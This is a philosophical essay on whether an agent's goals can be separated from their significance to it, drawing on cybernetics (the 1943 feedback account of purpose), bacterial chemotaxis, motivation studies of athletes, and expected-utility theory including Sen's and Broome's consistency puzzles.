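# Whether an Agent's Goals Can Be Understood Without an Account of Why They Matter to It

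## What it means to have a goal, and for the goal to matter

Goal-directed behaviour tends to reach or maintain some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Animals looking for food, people saving for a house, heating systems and programs that play games all show it. Two marks of it are persistence, meaning the system returns to course after a disturbance, and plasticity, meaning it reaches the outcome from different starting points. *Machine wanting*, a paper on whether ordinary computers could simulate human wants, treats both as characteristic of goal direction in general.

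Neither mark settles whether the outcome matters to the system pursuing it. Most people assume that outcomes matter to themselves and to dogs, but not to heating systems. There are several ways to read the question of whether one can model and explain the pursuit without considering whether the outcome matters to the system, and evidence that bears on one reading may be irrelevant to another.

### Four systems

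Philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency, so it helps to begin with a very simple device.

A room thermostat switches the heater on when the temperature falls below a setting and off when it rises above it. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. Anyone would say the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at the set temperature, such as 20 degrees. That temperature matters to a person in the room who minds the cold. To say that it also matters to the thermostat, one would have to find something that goes better or worse for the thermostat as the temperature varies, and there is no obvious candidate.

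The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. Rotation one way produces a more or less straight run, and a brief rotation the other way produces a tumble, after which the cell points in a new, roughly random direction. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) explain in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* that a signalling system inside the cell compares the present concentration of an attractant with the recent past, and that the cell runs if the concentration is rising and tumbles otherwise. The cell therefore wanders towards sugar, and it is natural to call food its goal. Things can go better or worse for the cell, since it dies if it finds no food. It can also fail to pursue its goal. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that one might describe a bacterium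 as failing to move up a sugar gradient, whereas it makes little sense to describe a planet as failing to follow its orbit.

Some biologists go further and hold that meaning plays a part in all living systems. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, setting out this view, cite a description of glucose as an "object worth pursuing" for the bacterium. To justify that description, one would want to show by experiment that the sugar's benefit has some influence on the swimming. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* approaches some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. He also found mutants that were no longer attracted to certain chemicals but could still metabolise them. Another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, behaves differently, according to later work that Egbert and colleagues review. A chemical look-alike that the cell cannot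 metabolise does not attract it, and blocking the metabolism of one attractant abolishes the attraction to that one alone. Even Adler's result now looks less clear. Later researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, one of the foods that Adler had found it to ignore. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, which uses a computer model to compare mechanisms that depend on metabolism with those that do not, cites evidence that both may operate in *E. coli*. How much of a mind this behaviour requires is a separate question. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, puts bacteria in a middle position, too adaptive to count as mere machines but without a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness to reasons.

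A chess program's goal is checkmate. It examines possible continuations, picks moves that lead towards won positions, and changes its line when the opponent replies unexpectedly. Its model of its small world is far richer than anything in a thermostat, but the goal matters to the program only if winning is worth something to it. Helm, in *Emotions and Motivation*, denies that winning is worth anything to the program, and contrasts it with persons and other animals, who pursue goals because they care.

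The fourth system is a person training for a race. She gets up early, runs set distances, eats differently, and switches to a bicycle when her knee hurts. Her goal is to finish. Nobody doubts that finishing can matter to her, so we would have to add an account of how it matters. *Pain During a Marathon Run*, a study of 1,251 recreational runners, mentions losing weight, getting fit, giving life meaning, coping with its problems and meeting people among the reasons people run marathons. Two runners could follow the same training plan for different reasons, and someone watching them train might not notice for months. The difference may show when the race is cancelled. In *Running behaviors, motivations, and injury risk during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 1,147 runners, comments about cancelled or uncertain races with no substitute came up 381 times, and comments about postponed or virtual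 races came up 229 times. One runner who had done some races virtually called this "fine, but NOT the same".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that only persons reflect on and care about what moves them. The runner, for example, may want to race but wish that she didn't want to. On this view, her motives can matter to her as well as her goals, which isn't true of a dog.

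### Content and significance

People who ask what a goal means to an agent may be asking about the goal's content or its significance. The content is the outcome that would satisfy the goal, under a particular description. The significance is whatever makes that outcome matter to the agent itself, and not only to an observer or designer.

Suppose a mouse crosses a kitchen floor to a piece of cheese. An experimenter who wants to know the content of its goal can put out wax that smells of cheese, some odourless fat, and a second piece of cheese in a new corner. If over many trials the mouse goes for fat wherever it lies and loses interest in the wax, she has good evidence that its goal is fat, rather than the smell or the place where the first piece lay. She may then know exactly which outcome would satisfy the mouse without knowing whether that outcome matters to it or whether its approach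 is only a reflex. Now suppose instead that she knows the mouse is starving and wretched, so that a meal would matter to it by any standard. She still doesn't know whether it is after cheese, fat, salt, or the place where it ate yesterday.

Either question can be answered first, but the answers may still have a common source. *Desire homuncularism*, an argument that builds on late work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes one. It starts from the claim that some goals have thin content, meaning that very many states of the world would satisfy them, including faked ones. The winning condition of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is supposed to be an example, as is a corporation's profit motive, which someone could in principle satisfy by tampering with a spreadsheet. A volunteer club is harder to fool, because its aims come from the varied motives of its members and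 a fraud would have to deceive every one of them. *Desire homuncularism* proposes that real minds resemble the club because they consist of parts that themselves care in some simple way, which ties the minds' goals more firmly to the world. If so, a goal can have rich content only if it matters to the agent. A sceptic can reply that the club is protected by the number of independent checks, and that an engineer could build those into a machine without building in any caring.

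There is no agreement on what significance is, but four accounts recur. An outcome may matter to a system because it affects the system's survival. It may matter because the system feels better with it or worse without it. It may matter because the agent judges it to be good or worth pursuing. Or it may matter because the agent cares about it, where care is a lasting attachment. *Five Theses About Caring* ascribes care to some animals as well as people, counts it as a form of valuing, and does not reduce it to belief, desire or emotion. The four systems are classified differently depending on which account is used. Food matters to the bacterium on the survival view, but on the other views only if bacteria feel, judge or care. The survival view is harder to apply to the runner, since a medal does little to keep her alive and the training may ruin her knees.

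### Whose goal it is

A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees because somebody turned the dial. This is a derived goal, one that a system has only because a designer, user or observer assigns it. An original goal belongs to the system regardless of what anyone assigns to it. A rough test is to change the assignment, leave the mechanism alone, and see whether the goal remains. If a physics teacher uses the thermostat to show a class how a metal strip bends in the heat, keeping a room warm is no longer its goal, although the strip bends as before. A laboratory that uses *E. coli* to manufacture insulin does not in the same way cancel whatever goal the cells had in swimming towards sugar. Chess programs are harder to classify. A program run only to warm a room would still select moves that lead to mate, which may suggest that mate is its own goal. But the electrical states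 inside the machine are arguably about mate only because people have agreed to read them as chess.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes a related contrast between a purpose outside a thing and one that is immanent, or inherent in it. It also reports a reading of Kant on which people credit organisms, but not artefacts, with a natural purposiveness because organisms can regenerate and reproduce. But on an instrumentalist view such as Dennett's, it is appropriate to ascribe goals wherever doing so predicts behaviour, so it matters little who built the system.

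A goal can come from somebody else without being derived. If the runner entered the race on her doctor's advice, and the doctor later changes his mind, she may go on training because the goal has become hers. The definition of an original goal also doesn't require that the goal matter to its owner. In *Teleology*, Tugby grounds many cases of goal-directedness in powers, roughly what a thing is disposed to do, and takes the resulting goals to be genuine and irreducible features of the world. Such a goal would count as the system's own without any appeal to survival, feeling, judgement or care.

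### Three readings of the question

Predictive separation is the claim that one can predict an agent's behaviour from its goals without mentioning significance. It fails if two systems have the same goal model (the same description of what they are after and how they can get it) but behave differently in new circumstances because the outcome matters to them in different ways.

A cycling experiment comes close to this test. In *When the Going Gets Tough*, Ntoumanis, Healy and colleagues (2013) gave 100 athletes the same goal of completing ten two-minute stages on an exercise bike. The resistance rose at each stage, in proportion to the rider's performance in an earlier maximal test. Riders were out if they fell below 70 revolutions a minute for more than five seconds, and they could quit at any time. Beforehand, they rated their reasons for pursuing the goal from 1 to 7. The psychologists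 averaged two of these ratings into a score for autonomous motives (the goal would give personally important information, or the challenge was enjoyable) and two into a score for controlled motives (others expected it, or failure would be embarrassing).

The average athlete completed about five stages. Autonomous motives predicted the number completed (standardised coefficient 0.50), but the coefficient for controlled motives (0.15) was not statistically significant. The pattern held when the psychologists adjusted for how hard the athletes thought the goal was, how confident they were and how much they trained. However, the simple correlation between autonomous motives and stages completed was 0.39, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, and self-reports on two-item scales are imprecise. In a second study, with 90 athletes, the psychologists tried to induce the motives by showing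 a video in which an actor talked about taking part in unrelated research. Athletes primed with autonomous motives again persisted longer.

Motives also seem to affect how easily people stop thinking about a goal after they give it up. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, describes a laboratory study by Ntoumanis and others of an unreachable goal. People with autonomous motives found it harder to stop thinking about the goal, even after they stopped pursuing it.

 

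*Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* adds that how difficult people found a goal and how likely they thought they were to achieve it did not fully explain the effects of motive.

A defender of predictive separation can reasonably reply that the cyclists did not share a goal model, since some wanted to learn something about themselves and some wanted to avoid embarrassment. A model that includes those further goals may predict the difference in persistence. Similarly, *E. coli* and *A. brasilense* may both climb a gradient of sugar but respond differently to a substitute that neither can digest. A modeller can attribute this to the content of their goals, with one seeking a certain kind of molecule and the other seeking energy. But if modellers may always add a goal after the event, nothing could refute predictive separation. A fair test fixes the goal model in advance and then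 checks whether information about significance improves the forecast. It is also less clear how to treat enjoyment of the challenge, which made up half of the autonomous score, as another goal.

Explanatory separation is the claim that goals explain behaviour fully without any mention of significance. The standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, suggests how they could. It holds that an action is intentional if the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way and make it rational from the agent's point of view, typically as a means to an end. On this theory, the runner is out at six because she wants to finish the race and believes that training will help. To refute explanatory separation, one would need a case in which we know the goal and the means completely and could predict the behaviour to the minute,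 but a proper question remains about why the agent does it, and only significance can answer it.

A second runner might have the same goal and schedule but train out of a compulsion she would gladly be rid of. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1992 that an agent can disown the attitudes that move her, so explaining her action by those attitudes alone leaves her out. Alfred Mele replied that she does take part in such cases, though in a defective way, and that the standard theory was never meant to describe human action at its best. If Mele is right, there is more to say about the second runner, but the explanation of her running was already complete. The two sides can agree on every forecast of what she will do and still disagree about what a full explanation must include, so better forecasts would not settle the dispute.

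Constitutive separation is the claim that a system can really have goals even if nothing matters to it. A single agreed example would establish the claim, but people dispute whether the obvious candidate, a chess program, literally has goals. Refuting the claim would require showing that some condition for having a goal also guarantees that something matters to the system. An account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and two co-authors could be a first step. On this account, an agent must maintain itself through its metabolism, and even the simplest organisms have the intrinsic goal of continuing to exist. On the encyclopedia's reading, this excludes artificial systems. One would still have to argue that self-maintenance is enough for things to matter to a system, and that only such agents have goals. Mogensen, by contrast, argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent could be autonomous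 without being a welfare subject, a being for whom things can go well or badly. Such an agent would be the example constitutive separation needs if things can matter only to welfare subjects, but not if judging an end worth pursuing is already a way for it to matter.

Either of these claims can be true while the other is false. A shopkeeper can predict what a banknote will buy without any theory of what makes it money. In the same way, predictive separation might hold for the mouse even if part of having a goal is that it matters to the agent. It is also possible that the chess program has real goals and no stake in them, while in people significance affects behaviour so much that we cannot predict it well without taking significance into account.

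## From 1943: purpose defined by feedback and behaviour

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In that paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. They thought teleology, the study of ends and purposes, had been discredited chiefly because people took it to imply that a later event causes an earlier one. They proposed to define purpose by what a thing does in relation to its surroundings, leaving aside how it works inside.

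Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds earlier versions of the idea among American philosophers and psychologists such as Ralph Barton Perry and Edward Tolman, whom Wiener had known as a graduate student at Harvard. They too treated purpose as a kind of behaviour and compared organisms with thermostats.

### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings as behaviour, and then repeatedly divide it in two. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which a soaring bird does not do. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is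 purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the frog could alter it. Teleological behaviour may also be predictive, as when a cat runs to where a mouse is about to be. An amoeba only follows a moving source, without predicting where it will go.

On this scheme, a thing can be designed for a purpose without having a goal. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does move towards one, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful. If they are right, and nothing matters to a torpedo, constitutive separation is true.

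They admit that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, but argue that human purpose is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the drink, not a sequence of muscle contractions. This is a good reason to believe that people have purposes, but not that torpedoes do. The argument for purpose in torpedoes depends on feedback.

### Steering by error

In negative feedback, the gap between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next. Engineers had long used this principle. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, begins with a water clock from the third century BC and goes on to James Watt's steam-engine governor of 1788. When the engine speeds up, the governor's two spinning balls swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and when it slows down, they drop and let in more.

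Suppose a torpedo has microphones that register the direction of a ship's engines, and the ship lies 40 degrees to the right of its heading. Those 40 degrees are the error. The steering mechanism corrects half of it by turning the torpedo 20 degrees to the right, which leaves a new error of 20 degrees. The next turn leaves 10, and the one after that would leave 5. If the ship swerves during that last turn and adds 30 degrees, the error becomes 35 instead, and the same rule then cuts it to 17.5. In general, if *e*ₙ is the error at step *n*, *k* is the fraction that each turn corrects, and *d*ₙ is the change in the ship's direction during the step, then

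*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*e*ₙ + *d*ₙ.

Each turn depends on sound that has already reached the torpedo, and the rule would be the same if the torpedo never hit anything, so nothing in this sequence requires the future to influence the past.

Feedback can also make errors grow if it overcorrects. If a machine turns back by two and a half times its error each time, an error of 40 degrees to the right becomes 60 to the left, then 90 to the right, then 135 to the left. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots like this until it misses its target. They noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function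 is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

The comparison supports predictive separation. The patient presumably wants the water and the machine presumably wants nothing, but the same description of error and correction seems to fit both. However, the paper compares patterns and reports no measurements. The formula also starts from a given target and has no term for giving up. The athletes on exercise bikes all had the same target but gave up at different stages, and their motives helped to predict when.

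### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor (not Charles Taylor, who criticised behaviourism in 1964) attacked the paper in 1950 for defining purpose too broadly. A runaway lorry, for example, supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to a wall, but hitting the wall is not its purpose. Taylor's own examples included a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. He doubted that anyone could pick out which of an inanimate process's actual results was its goal without tacitly bringing in some human purpose.

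Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. They accepted some of the breadth he complained of. Nahas points out that they changed the classification to let passive things have purposes, including a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. Tugby reports that they also said purposefulness comes in degrees, and that an observer can test a guess about a thing's goal by changing its situation and seeing whether its behaviour adjusts to suit.

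They also asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car. It may make no difference to the man on the road, since he can expect either car to turn when he turns. But if he survives and asks why it happened, he might learn that the human driver hated him, while there need not be any such explanation for the automatic car.

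Counting a compass needle as purposeful in the same sense as a mouse makes the theory consistent, but it also makes constitutive separation true almost by definition. We would then have to ask what the mouse has that the needle lacks, and the 1943 definition would not help us answer.

In his rejoinder, Taylor set out his own view that purposive behaviour involves desires and beliefs, including ones the agent is unaware of. He also raised the problem of goals that are never reached or do not exist, which proved harder to deal with than the pendulum.

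### Persistence and plasticity

Between 1950 and the 1970s, the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe purposeful behaviour more exactly by developing the two marks of persistence and plasticity. Braithwaite took plasticity to cover different environments as well as different starting points.

Tugby sets out Nagel's version, which is the most formal. In it, a system has parts A, B and C, each of which can be in various states, and the whole is in goal state G. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" towards G if the other parts compensate for such a change, keeping the system in G or bringing it back. The wider the range of variations it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is. Nagel's example is the water content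 of human blood. If too much water entered the blood, the activity of the kidneys, muscles or skin would change to compensate.

A marble in a bowl seems to pass the test, because it settles at the bottom from any starting point on the side and rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel did not want to say that reaching the bottom is the marble's goal, so he added that the states of the parts must be independent, meaning that the state of one part at a given moment must not fix the state of another. The governor meets this condition because, when it is disconnected from the engine, any speed of the engine can go with any speed of the governor's arms. The marble fails because its displacement fixes the restoring force. In a shallow bowl of radius *R*, the force towards the centre on a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the centre is about *mgx*/*R*, where *g* is the acceleration due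 to gravity.

Others exclude the marble by requiring a negative-feedback mechanism, with something like a sensor. Tugby wonders whether we need to exclude it, since we could call it goal-directed to a very low degree. Neither option appeals to significance. The governor passes even the strict tests, though nobody thinks a steady speed matters to it.

Nagel also thought that explaining something by its goal differs from explaining it by its causes only in emphasising where a process ends up rather than the conditions that produce it. This seems right for kidneys, and it favours explanatory separation. It is harder to say whether it is also right for someone who trains for a race, because her idea of the finish is among the causes of her training, and Nagel's analysis does not cover what it is for her to have that idea.

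### Searching for what is not there

Suppose a man searches his flat for keys he left in a taxi. He is obviously pursuing a goal, but no signal from the keys guides him and no route through the flat leads to them. Rosenblueth and colleagues require only that signals from the goal arrive at some time, so they could reply that he saw the keys yesterday. That reply would not work for a chemist who spends years looking for an element that does not exist.

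One repair is to define a goal by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the keys had been in the drawer, the man would have picked them up and stopped searching. The philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed a dog that is stuck in a cave and paws at the door. We can say that its goal is to get out because it would leave if the door opened. But as Tugby explains, drawing on the philosopher Lowell Nissen, the dog might feel freezing air on its nose and decide to stay. The conditional would then be false even though the dog had been trying to get out. We could add "provided that its goal does not change", but "goal" is the word we are trying to define. Adding "in ideal conditions" is hardly better, since we have to know the goal to say which conditions are ideal.

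Tugby also worries about what makes such conditionals true. For the dog, the natural answer is its goal. For the torpedo, a defender of the programme has a better answer, which is its wiring. Even if the torpedo circles in an empty sea until its fuel runs out, its wiring makes it true that it would have turned towards engine noise. But this answer abandons the original plan to define purpose without looking inside the object.

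The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that feedback comes from a representation of the goal inside the system rather than from the goal itself. The thermostat's dial, set to 20 degrees, represents that temperature even if the room never reaches it. This solves the problem with the keys, since the man has an idea of them wherever they are. But one can object that the dial represents 20 degrees only to people who read it. If so, the content of the thermostat's goal comes from its users, although the theory was meant to explain that content by the thermostat alone.

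### Fields that contain and direct

The biologist Daniel McShea looks for the source of guidance in the surroundings. In *Machine wanting* he argues that all goal-directed systems share a nested structure, in which a larger field contains a smaller entity and directs its movement. The entity also moves partly on its own, so it can stray and come back, and McShea takes this to explain why such systems show persistence and plasticity. For example, a random tumble may send a bacterium the wrong way in a sugar gradient, but the bacterium is still inside the gradient, which can guide it back. The theory also makes goals with missing objects less puzzling, because the field guides the cell whether or not a lump of sugar remains at the centre.

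Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* applies the theory to developing acorns, migrating sea turtles, self-driving cars and human intentions, and claims that it even explains falling rocks. McShea and Babcock use it to challenge several familiar divisions, including the one between systems that can intend, seek or prefer and those that cannot. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, draws a narrower category, which includes the "wantlike" behaviour of amoebas and thermostats but excludes a rock rolling downhill.

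*Machine wanting* also considers what a machine would need in order to want something. McShea claims that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions. He concludes that no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything. In *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action* (2016), the abstract of a talk, he adds that all deliberate thought and action depends on processes more like emotion than reasoning. He suggests that a human want is probably a neural field that contains the mechanism producing our behaviour. To build a machine that wants, engineers would have to reproduce that arrangement. McShea allows that the containment could in principle be virtual, in which case an ordinary computer could simulate behaviour driven by wants. But he sees reasons to think goal direction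 works better with physical containment, which might require a new kind of hardware.

McShea moves too quickly from logic to machines. A want cannot be the last line of a proof, but when a computer runs a proof, its states are physical events that can open valves and turn wheels. To show that the computer wants nothing, McShea must also claim that those states lack the right nested structure, and his concession about virtual containment makes that claim harder to defend. This nested structure is also too common to explain caring. If a falling rock has it too, something else must explain why a person's wants matter to her. McShea himself says that very little is known about wanting and caring, except that they are goal-directed. One of the Templeton Foundation's research questions is whether there are ways to tell a motivated AI system from one that works "purely 'robotically'".

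### Which outcome, and whose

A torpedo that reaches a ship also reaches a source of noise, a mass of steel and its own destruction. Each of these is a final condition, so the 1943 definition does not determine which one is the goal. A decoy that makes engine noise would separate the noise from the ship. If the torpedo follows the decoy, we might conclude that its goal was noise. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, since they thought that a machine's goal may differ from what its designer intended. But then the torpedo has not missed its goal by following the decoy, and it is hard to see how a machine could ever reliably pursue the wrong thing.

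A further experiment makes the goal even harder to identify. If someone fed false signals to the microphones, the torpedo would steer to balance them, even with no noise in the water. By the same reasoning, its goal would be a pair of balanced signals, which nobody would have guessed from watching it hunt ships. This may not matter much for prediction. In waters without decoys or experimenters, we can predict the torpedo's path equally well by assuming that it is after the ship or that it is balancing its microphones. Predictive separation therefore does not require a unique answer about the goal's content. Tugby thinks that there should nevertheless be a fact about what the goal is. His example is a baby who cries at night while its parents sleep through it. The crying might have been for milk, play or a cuddle, and the behaviour alone does not settle which.

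Nahas objects that these theories also leave out the agent who has the goal. When Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo intrinsically purposeful, they mean that seeking a target is part of how it works. In the older sense that Nahas takes from Aristotle and Kant, a purpose is intrinsic only if it comes from the being's own activity. He argues, with support from critics of cybernetics such as Hans Jonas, that a goal must originate from an agent who benefits when it is achieved. The torpedo does not benefit, because hitting its target destroys it. But people sometimes die for causes that do them no good, and their goals are still their own, so the requirement that the agent benefit seems weaker than the requirement that the goal originate from the agent.

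The other half, about where the goal comes from, is harder for the cyberneticists. If the navy removes the explosive and uses the torpedo for target practice, sinking ships is no longer its goal, so that goal seems to have been derived, like the thermostat's. But the torpedo still steers towards noise, and Rosenblueth and Wiener could call that its own goal. Nahas would deny this, because he thinks an artefact's purpose always presupposes an agent who makes or uses it.

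## From 1944: goals as a summary of choices

The feedback theory describes a system with one target. It is less useful for describing a person who wants several things and cannot have them all, because it has no measure of how much of one goal she would give up for another. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied such a measure in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, a single set of numbers, called her utility function, can represent them all.

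### From preferences to numbers

Suppose someone hopes to hear a concert. The best outcome, A, is a seat at the front, B is a seat at the back, and C is missing the concert. She prefers A to B and B to C. We could write down 1, 0.7 and 0 for the three outcomes, but 1, 0.2 and 0 would put them in the same order. To find out where B lies between the other two, we can offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If *p* is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she takes B. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. Suppose this happens when *p* is 0.7. If we set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0, then

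*u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can place any other outcome in the same way. Let D be hearing a recording of the concert, and suppose she finds D exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of A with a 0.6 chance of C. We can now predict a choice we have never seen her make, between D and an even chance of B or C. Since B is as good to her as a 0.7 chance of the front seat, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. D is worth 0.4, so she should take the recording.

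The theorem's current textbook version has four conditions. The person can compare any two options (completeness). If she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z (transitivity). For any option between the best and the worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is equally good to her (continuity). And if she prefers x to y, she also prefers a lottery containing x to an otherwise identical lottery containing y (independence). Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

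The numbers are partly arbitrary. If we replace *u* with 3*u* + 5, then A gets 8, B gets 7.1 and C gets 5, and the lottery is still worth the same as B, because 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. Squaring the original numbers would not work, because B would get 0.49 while the lottery would be worth 0.7, and she would have to prefer the lottery. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, we can choose the zero and the size of the unit, but B must lie seven tenths of the way from C to A.

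Two people can therefore have the same utility function even if the outcomes matter much more to one of them. Suppose the woman lives for music, while her neighbour would be mildly pleased by a front seat and would soon get over missing the concert. If he would also swap a back seat for a 0.7 chance of a front one, their utility functions for these three outcomes are the same. Adding other outcomes, such as losing a week's wages to pay for a ticket, could reveal the difference. But if choices depend only on how much one thing matters compared with another, someone who cares half as much as she does about everything, including wages, will make all the same choices as her. This supports predictive separation, at least for the overall level of caring.

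Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but many choices depend on chances that nobody gives us, such as the chance that a friend will be late or that a firm will fail. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Thoma (2021) explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, an option in Savage's framework assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage derives probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. If someone would rather have £100 if it rains tomorrow than £100 if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain more likely. If she is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls are red, her probability for rain is 0.6. Savage's probabilities are therefore degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia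 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism of expected utility also lets us take the probabilities to be objective chances.

Savage's method assumes that £100 is worth the same to her in either kind of weather. It would fail if the prize were an umbrella. Suppose she is indifferent between getting an umbrella if it rains and getting one if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather equally likely and want an umbrella equally in both. Or she may give rain a probability of 1/4 and value the umbrella three times as much when it rains, which would also make her indifferent, since 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. We cannot tell from her indifference which is true. Savage avoids the problem by requiring that an outcome be worth the same whatever the state of the world. To meet that requirement, we would have to describe the outcome more fully, perhaps as getting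 home dry, which we could do only if we knew what she wanted the umbrella for.

### Neither a cause nor a reason

Saying that the recording had a higher utility does not explain why the woman took it, because we gave it the higher number on the basis of her preferences. On this reading, a utility function is like a football league table. The table summarises past results and may help us predict the next one, but a team wins because of how it plays, not because of its place in the table. Similarly, the utility function does not cause the choice. It does not justify the choice either, since "I prefer it" is not yet a reason to prefer it.

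In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman argues that to say people maximise utility is only to say that they go as far up their ranking of the alternatives as they think they can. He warns against treating utility as a special good that people seek or accumulate. He adds that the axioms don't limit what people prefer, so someone who consistently sought pain and suffering could satisfy the axioms as easily as someone who looked after his own interests.

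Some people think the numbers do more than summarise choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) contrasts two views of probabilities. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and that probabilities are a way of representing patterns in them. Realists hold that probabilities represent a real psychological quantity that helps to cause the preferences. One could also be a realist about utility and take it to measure how strongly someone wants an outcome, in which case utility would help to explain the choice. But the theorem doesn't support this view over constructivism, because it shows only that a consistent chooser behaves as if she had such a quantity.

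A chess program could also choose consistently. If consistent choice were enough for having goals, constitutive separation would be true, because the program could have goals even though nothing mattered to it. But consistency is harder to define than it seems.

### The last apple

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes nothing when the fruit basket reaches him with one apple in it, but who would have taken an apple if there had been two. His choices violate a standard consistency condition, under which someone who chooses an option from a larger menu should also choose it from a smaller menu that still contains it. No utility function for "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, because it would have to assign each a higher value than the other.

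The puzzle disappears when we learn that he thinks it rude to take the last apple. He would most like to take an apple and leave one for somebody else. His second choice is to take nothing, and his last is to take the only apple left. His choices are consistent once we count three outcomes instead of two. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent just by comparing them with each other. We also need to know something outside them, such as what the person is trying to do.

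An observer might predict some of the guest's choices without asking about manners. If he saw the guest pass up the last biscuit and the last slice of ham, he could add a rule against taking the last of anything. The rule would fail when the guest was alone in his own kitchen, or when the host begged him to finish the fruit. An observer who knew that the guest wanted to avoid being rude would get these cases right the first time. But this advantage comes from knowing the content of the goal, and so far we haven't needed to know its significance. The guest may avoid rudeness because he is fond of his host or because he dreads embarrassment, and he would make the same choice about the apple in either case.

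### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome asked in the early 1990s how far this kind of redescription may go. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a circle, which transitivity forbids. Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down the mountains. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome, which he ranks higher, so his preferences don't form a circle.

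But anyone could say the same. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. He too could claim that tea instead of coffee is one outcome and tea instead of juice another. If every difference between two situations can count as a difference between outcomes, nobody's choices ever break transitivity. We could then fit a utility function even to someone who chose by tossing coins, but only after the coins had landed, and it wouldn't help us predict the next toss.

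Broome answers that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to mind being a coward or being rude to one's host, but not to mind, for its own sake, whether the drink one turned down was coffee or juice. So we cannot test whether someone's preferences are consistent until we know which things it is rational to care about. Moderate followers of David Hume think that reason cannot determine what we should want but does require our wants to be consistent. In Broome's view, they therefore cannot keep the second claim without giving up the first.

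They might reply that if Maurice prefers one way of staying at home to the other, then the two are different outcomes, whether or not his preference is rational. But nobody can offer him a choice between them, because staying at home is cowardly when his only alternative is the mountains and not when it is Rome. His choices will therefore never reveal the preference directly, and we would have to ask him or rely on what else we know about him.

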